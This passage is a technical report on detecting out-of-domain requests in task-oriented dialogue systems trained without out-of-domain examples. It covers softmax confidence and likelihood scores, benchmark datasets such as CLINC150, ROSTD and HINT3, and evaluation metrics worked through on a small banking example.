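# Detecting out-of-domain requests in task-oriented dialogue when the training data contain none

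## What the system must reject and what it may learn from

A task-oriented dialogue system does a limited set of jobs that people request in ordinary language. Examples include a bank's chat assistant and the automated voice that answers a company's telephone line and routes calls. The developers decide beforehand what users may ask the system to do. Each of these tasks is an intent, such as "transfer money", and an intent classifier matches each request to an intent, which the rest of the system then acts on. Users seldom know the list of intents, so some of their requests match nothing on it. These requests are called out-of-domain (OOD). Out-of-domain detection means recognising them so that the system gives a fallback reply ("I can't do that, but I can check your balance") instead of acting on a wrong guess.

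Suppose a banking assistant supports three intents: transferring money, checking a balance and reporting a lost card. When a customer writes "send 200 euros to my landlord", the classifier picks the transfer intent and the assistant asks for confirmation. This request is in-domain. "Open a joint account with my sister" is a near out-of-domain (OOD) request, because it is about banking and uses banking words but the assistant cannot carry it out. A question about who won last night's match is a far OOD request, because it has nothing to do with banking. The assistant should give the fallback reply to both OOD requests.

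Lane, Kawahara and colleagues (2007), in *Out-of-Domain Utterance Detection Using Classification Confidences of Multiple Topics*, put out-of-domain requests at around 20% of calls in two call-routing systems, AT&T's "How may I help you" and OASIS. The harm from missing one depends on the action the system takes for the wrong intent. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, write of "catastrophic failure". That phrase is strong for a chatbot that answers the wrong question but fair for one that moves money. Rejecting a request the system could have handled is usually less harmful, because the fallback reply only prompts the user to try again, as Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*.

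Near OOD requests are harder to detect. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) took a banking dataset with 15 intents, removed five that resembled the others, and used requests with those five intents as near OOD requests. With five training examples per remaining intent, a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa rejected 78% of the near OOD requests and 97% of the far ones. Two of the removed intents were "transfer" and "balance", which any bank would support. Whether a request is out-of-domain therefore depends on the system's list of intents, and when developers add to the list, some OOD requests become in-domain.

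### The task, and why a classifier alone cannot do it

Number the supported intents 1 to K. The developers have a training set of pairs (x, y), where x is a request and y is its intent, and every y lies between 1 and K. At test time a request may also carry the label K+1, which lumps together everything the system does not support. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, define the goal as a function, learned from the training pairs, that makes as few errors as possible over all K+1 labels. Most systems build it from three parts: a classifier that gives a probability p(y | x) to each of the K intents, an OOD score S(x) that is higher when the request looks more out-of-domain, and a threshold λ. The rule is then:

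- if S(x) > λ, give the fallback reply;
- otherwise, act on the intent with the highest p(y | x).

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues used nearly the simplest version. A neural network called an encoder maps the request to a vector h of 768 numbers. Another layer turns h into K probabilities, one for each intent, and the system accepts the most probable intent only if its probability exceeds a threshold. In the notation above, S(x) is one minus the highest probability.

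The score and the threshold are necessary because a K-way classifier has no way to say "none of these". Its last layer produces one number z per intent, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(z_y) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities always add up to one, so some intent always ranks highest, and it can get a high probability even when the request fits every intent badly. If the question about last night's match gets z values of 2.0 for transfer, 0.5 for balance and 0.1 for lost card, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, and the assistant starts a transfer. If all three values were ten lower, as if the network had found hardly any evidence for any of the intents, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between the values.

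Adding an output for "none of these" does not help if the training data contain no such requests, because every training example pushes that output down and the classifier learns never to use it. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) illustrates this limit with a RoBERTa classifier that scored 96.8% on the intents of one application but exactly 0% on those of another, because its output layer had no slots for the new labels.

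The definition concerns what the user wants, not how they phrase it. Lang and colleagues distinguish a change in meaning, where a request belongs to no known category, from a change in style or source, where the wording is unfamiliar but the category is known. "Pay Anna back for dinner" may look like nothing in the training data, but it is still a transfer request, and a detector should not reject it.

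### Why developers train without OOD examples

*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons against relying on collected examples of unsupported requests for training. First, as a successful system gains users and intents, its in-domain data grow until nobody can write OOD examples in proportion, so the classes become steadily more imbalanced. Second, OOD is an open class. Users bring slang, rhetorical questions and mixtures of languages, and a limited set of examples will not cover that variety.

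Larson and colleagues' results support the worry about imbalance, at least for simpler classifiers. They trained models on 150 intents plus a 151st class of 100 OOD queries. When they halved the in-domain training data but kept all 100 OOD queries, the share of OOD test queries detected rose from 9.7% to 23.2% for the text classifier FastText and from 45.3% to 55.0% for the open-source toolkit Rasa, presumably because the OOD class made up a larger part of the training data. The share hardly changed for BERT, a pre-trained language model (40.3% against 40.9%).

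OOD requests are also laborious to collect. Larson and colleagues used prompts aimed at eliciting them, but only about 69% of the resulting queries were OOD, and someone with expert knowledge of all 150 intents had to check them. Lane and colleagues add that gathering relevant requests typically requires a working system, and that OOD data from one application do not carry over to the next. Lang and colleagues warn that a small sample can bias the detector towards the kinds of OOD request in that sample.

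OOD examples can still help in training, and systems are trained without them because they are scarce. Lane and colleagues concede that modelling OOD requests explicitly works better when the data exist. In experiments by Larson and colleagues, BERT caught 40.3% of OOD queries with 100 OOD queries in its training data and 59.2% with 250.

This idea predates the current neural methods. In *Topic classification and verification modeling for out-of-domain utterance detection*, Kawahara, Lane and colleagues (2004) combined topic classifiers with a second step, in-domain verification, and the 2007 article showed how to train that step on in-domain utterances only. The application was a Japanese-to-English phrasebook for travellers. Each of 11 travel topics had its own classifier, which gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The verifier took a weighted sum of these confidences and accepted the utterance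 if the sum passed a threshold. To learn the weights without OOD data, Lane and colleagues treated one topic as unsupported, removed its classifier, and fitted the remaining weights to tell that topic's sentences from the rest. They repeated this for every topic and averaged the results.

They reported the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the share of OOD utterances accepted equals the share of in-domain utterances rejected. On transcribed speech it fell from 18.9%, for a baseline that used only the highest topic confidence, to 10.0%. A reference verifier trained on the OOD test utterances themselves did about as well, which is a strong result for a method trained on no OOD utterances. Near OOD utterances were already harder to detect. With speech recogniser output, the error was 11.8% on unrelated utterances and 22.7% when the researchers removed shopping, an ordinary travel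 topic, from the supported set.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Neural sentence embedding using only in-domain sentences for out-of-domain sentence detection*, applied neural encoders to the same problem. They trained a recurrent network to sort Korean sentences into eight supported domains and used its last hidden layer as a vector for each sentence. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on the vectors of in-domain sentences. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar vectors less accurately than familiar ones, so the rebuilding error serves as the OOD score. Their method had an equal error rate of 7.0%, compared with 13.7% for their implementation of the 2007 method on word counts.

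That 7.0% is a little suspect. Ryu and colleagues tried three optimisers and two layer sizes but printed only the best result, and they describe a data split with a training part and a test part but no validation part. They seem to have chosen the best configuration partly by its results on the OOD test sentences, even though those sentences were absent from training. Even without such selection, an equal error rate has a related weakness, because finding the threshold where the two errors are equal requires labelled OOD requests.

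### Three settings under one name

"No OOD data in training" therefore leaves open what happened between training and the final test. Three settings are in use.

In the strictest setting, developers see no out-of-domain (OOD) requests before the final test. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) address this setting in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*. Their method draws a sphere around each intent's training examples and learns its radius from those examples alone. They also ran OpenMax, an older method that is normally tuned on examples of unknown classes, but kept its default settings because they had no such examples.

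More often there is an OOD validation set: labelled OOD requests that stay out of training but help to choose a threshold, a learning rate or a saved version of the model. Gangal and colleagues call their work unsupervised and pick the threshold with the best validation score. In their experiments on the Snips dataset, that validation set contains the intents they had removed from training, relabelled as OOD. (They were stricter about the saved version of a classifier, which they chose on in-domain validation data only.)

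*Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2021) defines unsupervised detection as having labelled in-domain data but no labelled OOD samples. However, its appendix describes setting thresholds on a development set that contains 100 OOD queries. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues used even more OOD data for tuning in their few-shot experiments. Their banking classifier learned from 50 in-domain examples, while its development data included 400 near OOD and 200 far OOD requests. A bank is unlikely to have collected 600 unsupported requests but only five examples of each request type it supports.

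The remaining setting, which most researchers call supervised, includes real OOD requests in the training data, as Larson and colleagues did with their 151st class. This does not always catch more OOD queries than a threshold chosen on validation data. On the full dataset, BERT caught 40.3% with the extra class and 52.3% with a threshold, while Rasa caught 45.3% with the extra class and 31.2% with a threshold.

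In the dialogue literature, "unsupervised OOD detection" usually means that no real OOD requests were used in training. The typical experiment still has an OOD validation set, and detectors trained on artificial OOD examples often go under the same heading. *Metric Learning and Adaptive Boundary for Out-of-Domain Detection* (2022) uses the label *Out-of-domain Data Independent*, which describes what is missing more literally. *Cluster-aware Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) uses "unsupervised" in a second sense, to mean that the in-domain data have no labels either, which is a different and harder problem.

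The distinction affects who can rely on a published score. If the threshold was tuned on OOD validation requests, the score shows roughly what a team with a year of chat logs can expect. A team launching a new assistant has no such requests to tune on, so it can't count on the same result. The score also depends on how closely the validation requests resemble the test requests. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) keep the OOD categories for training, validation and testing separate. They acknowledge that the training and test categories overlapped in the previous version, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

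### Other names for the problem

In this report, an in-domain request is one the system supports. Larson and colleagues use "out-of-scope" to mean what this report calls out-of-domain. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues call near OOD requests "in-domain out-of-scope" because these requests concern the bank's own topics. Ryu and colleagues count a sentence as in-domain if it belongs to one of the supported domains, which, read literally, includes an unsupported banking request.

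"Unknown intent detection" and "open intent classification" usually indicate an experiment in which researchers remove some intents from a labelled dataset and use them as the OOD class. Zhang, Xu and Lin treat the task as sorting requests into the known intents plus one open class, so a system must also name the right intent for each request it accepts. "Open-set recognition" comes from computer vision, and *OpenOOD v1.5* treats it as another formulation of the same problem. In that paper, OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", a wider term that can also cover supported requests in an unusual style. The vocabulary has not settled, and Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) use "out-of-scope", "out-of-domain", "unknown" and "open intent" side by side in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*.

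### The measures, worked on ten requests

The banking assistant receives ten requests, six in-domain and four OOD, and rejects any with an OOD score above 0.5.

| Request | True label | OOD score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| send 200 euros to my landlord | transfer | 0.05 | transfer |
| how much is in my account | balance | 0.10 | balance |
| I've lost my card | lost card | 0.15 | lost card |
| am I overdrawn | balance | 0.35 | balance |
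| pay Anna back for dinner | transfer | 0.55 | fallback |
| my wallet's gone, card and all | lost card | 0.70 | fallback |
| raise my overdraft limit | OOD (near) | 0.30 | balance |
| open a joint account with my sister | OOD (near) | 0.75 | fallback |
| find me a series to watch | OOD (far) | 0.90 | fallback |
| who won the match last night | OOD (far) | 0.95 | fallback |

Suppose a system receives four out-of-domain (OOD) requests and six in-domain ones, and rejects three of the OOD requests and two of the in-domain ones. OOD recall is the share of OOD requests that the system rejects, three of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of rejected requests that are OOD, three of five, or 60%. The false rejection rate is the share of in-domain requests that the system rejects, two of six, or 33%.

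All three depend on the threshold. At 0.72, the system would reject the same three OOD requests and no supported ones, so the false rejection rate would drop to zero without lowering recall. But only someone who can see the last four rows would know that recall stays the same.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD request scores higher than a random in-domain one, so scoring by chance gives 0.5. Four OOD and six in-domain requests make 24 pairs. The three highest-scoring OOD requests each score higher than all six in-domain ones, and the overdraft request scores higher than three, which gives 21 of 24, or 0.875.

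Macro-F1 also accounts for whether the system assigned the right intent to the requests it accepted. For each class, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average over the K intents and the OOD class. Transfer and lost card each have perfect precision, but the system missed one of the two requests in each class, so each has an F1 of 0.67. For balance, the system found both requests but wrongly included the overdraft request, which gives 0.80. The OOD class has an F1 of 0.67, so the average is 0.70.

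FPR@95 is the false rejection rate at the threshold where OOD recall reaches 95%. With only four OOD requests, the system must catch all four to reach 95%, so the threshold must be just below 0.30. The system then also rejects three of the six in-domain requests, so FPR@95 is 50%. This calculation treats OOD as the positive class, as *OpenOOD v1.5* does. Lang and colleagues treat in-domain as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD requests the system accepts when it accepts 95% of in-domain ones. For these ten requests, that is one of four, or 25%.

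Gangal and colleagues describe FPR@95 differently again, as the fraction of rejected requests that are in-domain, which here would be three of seven, or 43%. This must be a slip, because they report an FPR@95 of 100%, and that fraction can't reach 100% when the rejected requests include 95% of the OOD ones. They presumably computed the ordinary false rejection rate.

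## Collecting out-of-domain requests for the test

All of these measures require labelled OOD requests, so even a team that trains without any must find some for the test. Researchers mostly get them in four ways. They pay people to write requests that the system does not support, keep the unsupported requests that workers wrote by mistake when trying to write supported ones, hold out some intents from a labelled dataset and treat their requests as OOD, or borrow texts from another corpus. A few companies have also labelled messages to their live chatbots. The source can affect the results, because a detector can do well on one kind of OOD request and badly on another.

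### Requests that people write for the test

The usual dataset is CLINC150, which Larson and colleagues built for the experiments described above. Its 22,500 in-domain queries cover 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Another 1,200 queries are out-of-domain. All the queries are in English, and each makes a single request.

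Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers 20 cents a task to write the queries. In a "scoping" task, workers wrote questions and commands they might give an artificial assistant on a certain topic, and the researchers grouped the results into intents. Workers then rephrased existing queries or responded to scenarios such as "pretend you need to book a flight, what would you say?" For the OOD queries, the researchers reused the scoping and scenario tasks but took the topics from Quora, Wikipedia and similar sources. They used at most four queries from each prompt so that no single topic would dominate.

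Skipping the expert check would have distorted the test. If the researchers had labelled every query as OOD, a perfect detector would still have accepted those that matched a supported intent, so its measured OOD recall would have been about 69%, the same as the yield mentioned earlier.

The rest of the OOD queries are mistakes by workers who tried to write a query for one of the 150 intents but produced one that matched none of them. Such queries cost nothing extra to collect and tend to fall close to the supported intents, where detection is hardest. But their writers had just read a description of a supported task, while real users often don't know what the system supports. In CLINC150, mistakes and purpose-written queries have the same label, so a score combines performance on both.

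Larson and colleagues put 100 OOD queries in the training set, 100 in the validation set and 1,000 in the test set. They split the in-domain queries by worker, so that one person's phrasing habits would not appear in both training and test data, and the OOD queries by prompt, so that validation topics would not reappear in the test. The same method produced the in-domain and OOD queries, so they are similar in style. For example, "How are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom" are both OOD but are phrased like in-domain queries.

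Gangal and colleagues made ROSTD, a set of about 4,590 OOD sentences, because they wanted more OOD examples than existing datasets offered. It accompanies an older English dataset of some 43,000 requests about alarms, reminders and weather. The writers saw five examples of each supported intent, could scroll through more, and had to write grammatical, sensible sentences that fitted none of the intents. Two annotators who had not written any sentences then labelled each one. The researchers kept a sentence if both annotators labelled it OOD and discarded it if both labelled it in-domain. A third annotator settled disagreements. Finally, the researchers removed sentences of fewer than three words.

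They also sorted the sentences by hand into six categories, and a sentence could belong to more than one:

- underspecified queries, 33.94% of the set ("how many jobs is having been lost")
- subjective questions, 27.99% ("What color goes well with navy blue?")
- actions beyond the system's power, 20.55% ("fix a pot of coffee")
- questions about the user's own past actions ("how much did I spend yesterday")
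- plain statements ("all Star Wars movie are great")
- speculative questions ("when is the next episode of General Hospital")

Paid annotators wrote the sentences in ROSTD, so "real", which the R stands for, is a slight overstatement. The grammar rule was meant to keep out gibberish, which any detector would catch. It also discourages the slang and mixed languages that Gangal and colleagues cite as a reason OOD requests are hard to cover.

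### Held-out intents

Removing intents from an existing dataset takes almost no work, because the requests are already labelled. The common procedure comes from *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss* (Lin and Xu, 2019). Lin and Xu randomly choose 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known, favouring those with many examples, and delete the others from the training and validation data. The test set keeps every intent, and all requests from the deleted ones count as a single unknown class. The published score is an average over ten runs.

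Their main example is SNIPS, a voice-assistant dataset with seven intents: playing music, adding to a playlist, booking a restaurant, getting the weather, rating a book, searching for a creative work and finding film screenings. It has 13,084 training requests and 700 test requests, spread about evenly over the intents. Keeping three quarters of the intents leaves roughly five. If the draw removes the weather and playlist intents, the training set loses about 3,700 requests, and the test has 500 in-domain requests and 200 OOD ones. The playlist requests are near OOD, because the system still plays music, while the weather requests resemble nothing it supports. A different draw would make the test easier or harder.

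At 25%, only one or two intents remain. Lin and Xu's simplest baseline rejects a request when the highest softmax probability is below 0.5. With two intents, the higher probability is always at least 0.5, so the baseline cannot reject anything. Its F1 of 0.0 in that setting results from the threshold and is not evidence of how well softmax confidence works as an OOD score.

Gangal and colleagues adapted the procedure and kept enough intents to cover at least 75% of the training examples. Each SNIPS intent has about 14% of the examples, so five intents cover only about 71%. A literal reading of the rule means keeping six intents, which leaves only one to represent out-of-domain requests.

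Larson and colleagues object that held-out intents supply only "a small set of coherent classes". A hundred test requests about the weather all ask for much the same thing. An encoder will probably turn them into similar vectors, so a detector tends to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Two hundred OOD requests from two intents are therefore much weaker evidence than two hundred unrelated ones. Real OOD requests are more varied, with one user asking about job losses and the next asking for coffee. Held-out intents are also tasks that somebody once thought an assistant should support, which excludes most of the strange things people ask for.

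An advantage of held-out intents is that they can be very close to the supported ones. Lin and Xu also used ATIS, a dataset of 18 intents about air travel. With 75% of intents known, their method's F1 was 78.8 on SNIPS but only 39.6 on ATIS. They attribute the drop to intents that overlap in meaning, such as "flight" and "flight_no". That is plausible, but ATIS also has far more requests for some intents than for others, and the weighted draw tends to keep the common intents as known. This leaves few OOD requests in the test, which lowers precision, and therefore F1, even for an equally good detector.

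### Texts from another corpus

Far OOD examples are easy to find in other datasets. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), for instance, treats a collection of newsgroup posts as in-domain and texts from several other datasets as OOD. For its near OOD tests, it splits single datasets by class, and detection is much harder in those tests.

Borrowing out-of-domain requests from another corpus can distort the test, because corpora differ in many ways besides topic. For example, Larson and colleagues put all CLINC150 queries in lower case and removed the final punctuation. If someone adds those queries to a bank's chat logs, which contain capitals and question marks, a detector can separate the two by typography alone. Anyone who combines corpora should remove such differences first.

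Texts written for another task are even less useful. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) leaves them out on the grounds that users usually know what a system is for. Customers may ask a banking assistant for things it can't do, but they are unlikely to send it film reviews. Testing with film reviews can expose a broken detector, but a detector that rejects them may still accept a request the assistant can't handle, such as one for a joint account.

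### The source changes which detector wins

Gangal and colleagues' results show how much this choice matters. The table gives AUROC in percent for three OOD scores. Softmax confidence is the score from the previous section, based on the highest intent probability. Plain likelihood is the probability that a language model trained on the in-domain requests assigns to a request, with a low value indicating OOD. The last row uses the same kind of classifier as the first but compares all its intent probabilities with the intents' shares of the training data.

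| OOD score | ROSTD | SNIPS, 75% known |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.75 | 93.51 |
| Plain likelihood | 95.42 | 81.72 |
| Probabilities compared with intent shares | 95.78 | 94.51 |

Confidence outperforms likelihood by about 12 points on SNIPS, so a team that tested only on SNIPS would choose confidence. On ROSTD, likelihood outperforms confidence by about 25 points. The SNIPS figures vary by several points depending on which intents are held out, but this variation is too small to explain the reversal.

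*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* offers a likely explanation. It distinguishes features that determine a text's class from background features, such as style and genre, that do not. A classifier learns mostly the features that determine class, while a language model is sensitive to both kinds. When the OOD texts were news stories from unseen categories, the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 78.9 and the language model's likelihood had 60.2. When the training data were short film reviews and the OOD texts were longer reviews from another site, likelihood reached 97.9 and confidence only 66.2.

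SNIPS resembles the news experiment because the held-out requests come from the same collection as the rest and differ only in intent. In ROSTD, other people wrote the OOD sentences under other instructions, so the wording changes along with the intent. That change makes the OOD sentences easier to detect by likelihood, but the advantage may not carry over to a real system. In the film experiment, the classifier still classified 92.0% of the longer reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of the familiar ones. A dialogue system should accept supported requests even when their wording is unfamiliar.

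The last row of the table suggests a second cause. A score from the same classifier does as well as likelihood on ROSTD, so the classifier's output contains useful information that the highest probability alone leaves out. ROSTD's supported intents are unequal in size, and an unsure classifier can still give a common intent a high probability, which looks like confidence. SNIPS is nearly balanced, so this problem hardly arises there. Because the two test sets differ in their in-domain data as well as their OOD requests, the reversal cannot be attributed to the OOD requests alone.

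### Near and far OOD requests

Larson and colleagues considered held-out classes too different from the supported ones to make a realistic test. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues argue that CLINC150's OOD queries are so unlike the supported intents that they are easy to reject. Both can be right, since researchers choose how similar held-out intents are to the supported ones. The complaint about CLINC150 is fair for a single-domain system. Of 100 OOD queries from its validation set, four were about banking and none were about credit cards.

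Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore built two datasets with both kinds of OOD request. One, CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS, combines the banking test described earlier with a credit-card test built the same way, by removing five intents from a CLINC150 domain. The banking system can then answer questions about how much a bill is but not when it is due. Each domain's test has 500 in-domain requests, 350 near OOD requests from the removed intents and 1,000 far OOD requests from CLINC150's own OOD queries.

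BANKING77-OOS starts from BANKING77, a dataset of 13,083 queries in 77 narrow banking intents. These intents are so similar that removing 27 of them at random was enough to produce near OOD requests. For instance, questions about how long a card takes to arrive became OOD, while questions about a card that has not arrived stayed in-domain. The far OOD requests again come from CLINC150.

The following results are for RoBERTa with five training examples per intent. In-domain accuracy is the share of supported requests that the system accepted and matched to the right intent.

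| Test | In-domain accuracy | OOD recall | OOD precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, near | 83.8% | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Banking, far | 83.8% | 97.0% | 92.9% |
| Credit cards, near | 64.5% | 86.8% | 63.3% |
| Credit cards, far | 81.2% | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| BANKING77-OOS, near | 43.0% | 83.1% | 46.3% |
| BANKING77-OOS, far | 62.1% | 93.9% | 68.7% |

Recall alone understates the difficulty of near OOD requests, because the researchers tuned the threshold separately for near and far tests. On BANKING77-OOS, the system rejected 83.1% of near OOD requests, more than the 78.4% in banking. But it handled only 43% of supported requests correctly, so a bank could hardly use it.

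In banking, on the other hand, most of the 14-point gap in precision comes from the different numbers of OOD requests in the two tests, 1,000 far and 350 near. Recall and precision together imply that the system wrongly rejected about 75 of the 500 in-domain requests in each test. With only 350 far requests and the same error rates, precision on the far test would have been about 82% instead of 92.9%. The fall in recall from 97.0% to 78.4% is therefore better evidence that near requests are harder.

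Classifiers may confuse two intents because they share vocabulary. Requests about when a bill is due and requests about how much it is both contain "bill" and "pay", for example. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this explanation on RoBERTa classifiers trained with all the available examples. They took the intent pairs that the classifier confused most, hid the five words that the two intents shared most often, and ran the evaluation again. The classifier still confused most of the pairs. In one credit-card example, only "i'd … to make my … … better" remained, and the classifier matched it to a change of credit limit with a confidence of 0.86.

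So shared keywords cannot be the whole cause. The test does not show what else is responsible, because a sentence without its main words is itself an unusual input, and a softmax classifier can be confident about unusual inputs too. But the result suggests that filtering out a few ambiguous words will not solve the problem.

A language model can also write near OOD requests. *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* (2024) describes five such test sets, whose requests share features with supported ones but match no supported intent. The three classifiers tested on them performed poorly. Generating requests this way costs little and avoids the narrowness of held-out intents, but the requests still need checking against the supported list, and they have ChatGPT's wording rather than a customer's.

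### Requests from real users

*HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known public test from live traffic. It uses the first messages that users sent to three chatbots over 15 days. The bots served a mattress shop (SOFMattress), a seller of fitness supplements (Curekart) and an online gaming site (Powerplay11). Domain experts wrote the training requests and included no OOD examples, because the range of possible ones is endless.

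Some of the OOD messages are of a kind that holding out an intent could not produce. Customers of the mattress shop asked how it would deliver during the Covid lockdown, and all four commercial platforms in the study matched the question to an intent for checking whether the shop delivers to a postcode. Delivery is an ordinary topic for a shop, but the developers had not foreseen the lockdown.

OOD messages were also far more common than in most constructed tests. They made up 42% of the SOFMattress test set, 54% of Curekart's and 72% of Powerplay11's, compared with 18% of CLINC150's. This proportion affects some measures, such as precision, even if the detector stays the same. A detector with an OOD recall of 80% and a false rejection rate of 10% would have a precision of 64% on CLINC150 and 95% on Powerplay11.

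Labels on real messages can still be wrong. Arora and colleagues marked every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as OOD, even if the bot supported the request, so a detector that correctly accepted such a message would lose points. Another message, about a 20% discount during lockdown, is labelled OOD although the mattress bot has an intent for offers. Annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the labels before experts settled the conflicts. Since the set contains only opening messages, it cannot test how detectors handle requests that depend on earlier turns.

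Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, combined HINT3 with seven other datasets in a benchmark that counts near and far OOD requests separately. They worked on an IBM platform with more than 10,000 customers and report that chatbot designers expect the platform to recognise unsupported requests on a bot's own topics. The benchmark creates near OOD requests by holding out intents and counts all of HINT3's original OOD messages as far OOD. Many of those messages must be near OOD, because Arora and colleagues describe messages about the companies' own business, such as a question about missing basketball teams on the gaming site. The "far OOD" scores for HINT3 therefore include many near OOD requests.

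Newer collections from real traffic exist, but few outsiders can use them. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,492 utterances from their company's deployed system, which has 42 intents. When a fine-tuned language model made every final decision, the system caught 69.8% of OOD utterances. Of the utterances it rejected, 50.8% were OOD and the rest were requests it supported. On the three HINT3 sets, a variant that sent only uncertain utterances to the language model caught between 74% and 84% of OOD utterances.

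*Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) uses three in-house datasets from banking, insurance and telecommunications. The wording comes from real applications, but the OOD requests come from holding out half of the intents in each dataset. The datasets therefore test a detector on how customers write, but not on the unexpected things they ask for. A simple threshold baseline caught 81.7% of OOD requests in the in-house banking data but only 42.5% in BANKING77. This difference probably comes from the amount of training data rather than from real OOD requests being easier to detect. The in-house data had about 10 training examples per intent, compared with 130 in BANKING77, so the classifier was presumably less confident about all requests, and a fixed threshold of 0.9 then rejected more of them, both in-domain and OOD.

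*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) uses dialogues from television shows and conversations with a hospital receptionist robot. Both collections include out-of-domain utterances, though the television dialogues are not requests to a machine.

Cleaning a log can remove the messages that an OOD test needs. In *From Synthetic to Native*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) published about 30,000 customer queries from the delivery company J&T Express, selected from 600,000 records. They excluded utterances without a clear intent and assigned every remaining query to one of 17 intents, so the dataset has no OOD class. It does show that tidier text can raise accuracy. Most models were more accurate on machine-translated queries than on queries customers had written in the same language, usually by one to three points. Part of that gap comes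 from the selection, because He and colleagues translated only queries that two language models had classified correctly.

Researchers cannot use many other logs for privacy reasons. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) describes work for Axya, a manufacturing procurement company that cannot share its customers' conversations for legal and contractual reasons. The experiments instead use BANKING77 and CLINC150, with artificial noise added to imitate real messages. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (2026) also reports results on CLINC150, BANKING77 and StackOverflow, a set of technical questions in 20 classes.

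## Scoring requests by classifier confidence and text likelihood

Softmax confidence and plain likelihood, which ranked in opposite orders on ROSTD and SNIPS, are among the scores that require the least computation. Both come from models that need only in-domain requests for training, and the system already has one of these models, the intent classifier.

### Softmax confidence

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability, as a baseline in 2016, and researchers still compare new detectors with it. In symbols, the OOD score is

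S(x) = 1 − max_y p(y | x)

The inputs z to the softmax function are called logits. Suppose a request gets logits of 4 for transfer, 1 for balance and 0 for lost card. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3, so the transfer intent has a probability of 0.94 and the OOD score is 0.06. Another request gets logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.72 and 2.46, so the top probability is 0.39 and the score is 0.61. With a threshold of 0.5, the system acts on the first request and rejects the second.

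This works when an OOD request has little in common with any intent, so that the logits stay close together, but training does not ensure that they do. Training lowers −log p(y | x) for the correct intent of each in-domain request, and this loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises further above the others, so no training example favors a narrow gap. If the word "account" occurs only in balance requests, the classifier can learn to treat it as near-conclusive evidence of the balance intent. "Open a joint account with my sister" then gets a high balance logit, and the words "joint" and "sister" don't lower it, because the classifier never had to learn how they should affect its decision.

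The last layer can amplify such evidence. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in the request's vector, plus a constant for each intent, so doubling those numbers doubles the weighted sums. If the constants are zero, logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 8, 2 and 0, and confidence rises from 0.94 to 0.997, even though the new vector may be further from every training example.

Confident errors of this kind are common in image classification. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a range of image classifiers accepted, on average, 66.5% of OOD images when the softmax confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. Error rates were also very high for BART, a language model trained on pairs of sentences.

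A supported request can also get low confidence. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a hypothesis from work on images that when many classes look alike, a classifier may spread its probability over several of them because the exact class is hard to determine, not because the image is unfamiliar. The same problem could arise with BANKING77, whose intents are narrow. A customer's message about a new card that hasn't arrived on time may get low confidence just because two or three supported intents concern late cards.

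### Temperature, entropy and intent frequencies

One variant divides all the logits by a temperature τ before applying softmax. A τ above 1 flattens the probabilities. The top intent stays the same, but with three or more intents the order in which requests look OOD can change. For a very large τ, exp(z/τ) is close to 1 + z/τ, and the top probability is approximately

(1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z_mean)/τ)

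where z_max is the highest of the K logits and z_mean is their average. All the probabilities are then close to 1/K, but they still rank requests by how far the top logit exceeds the average one. Compare logits of (5, 4, −3) with logits of (3, 1, 1). At τ = 1 the confidences are 0.73 and 0.79, so the first request looks more out-of-domain. At τ = 1000 what counts is the lead over the average, which is 3.0 for the first and 1.3 for the second, so the order reverses. The first request is a close call between two intents, and a high temperature penalises that less.

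Another variant is entropy, which uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest:

H = −Σ_y p(y | x) log p(y | x)

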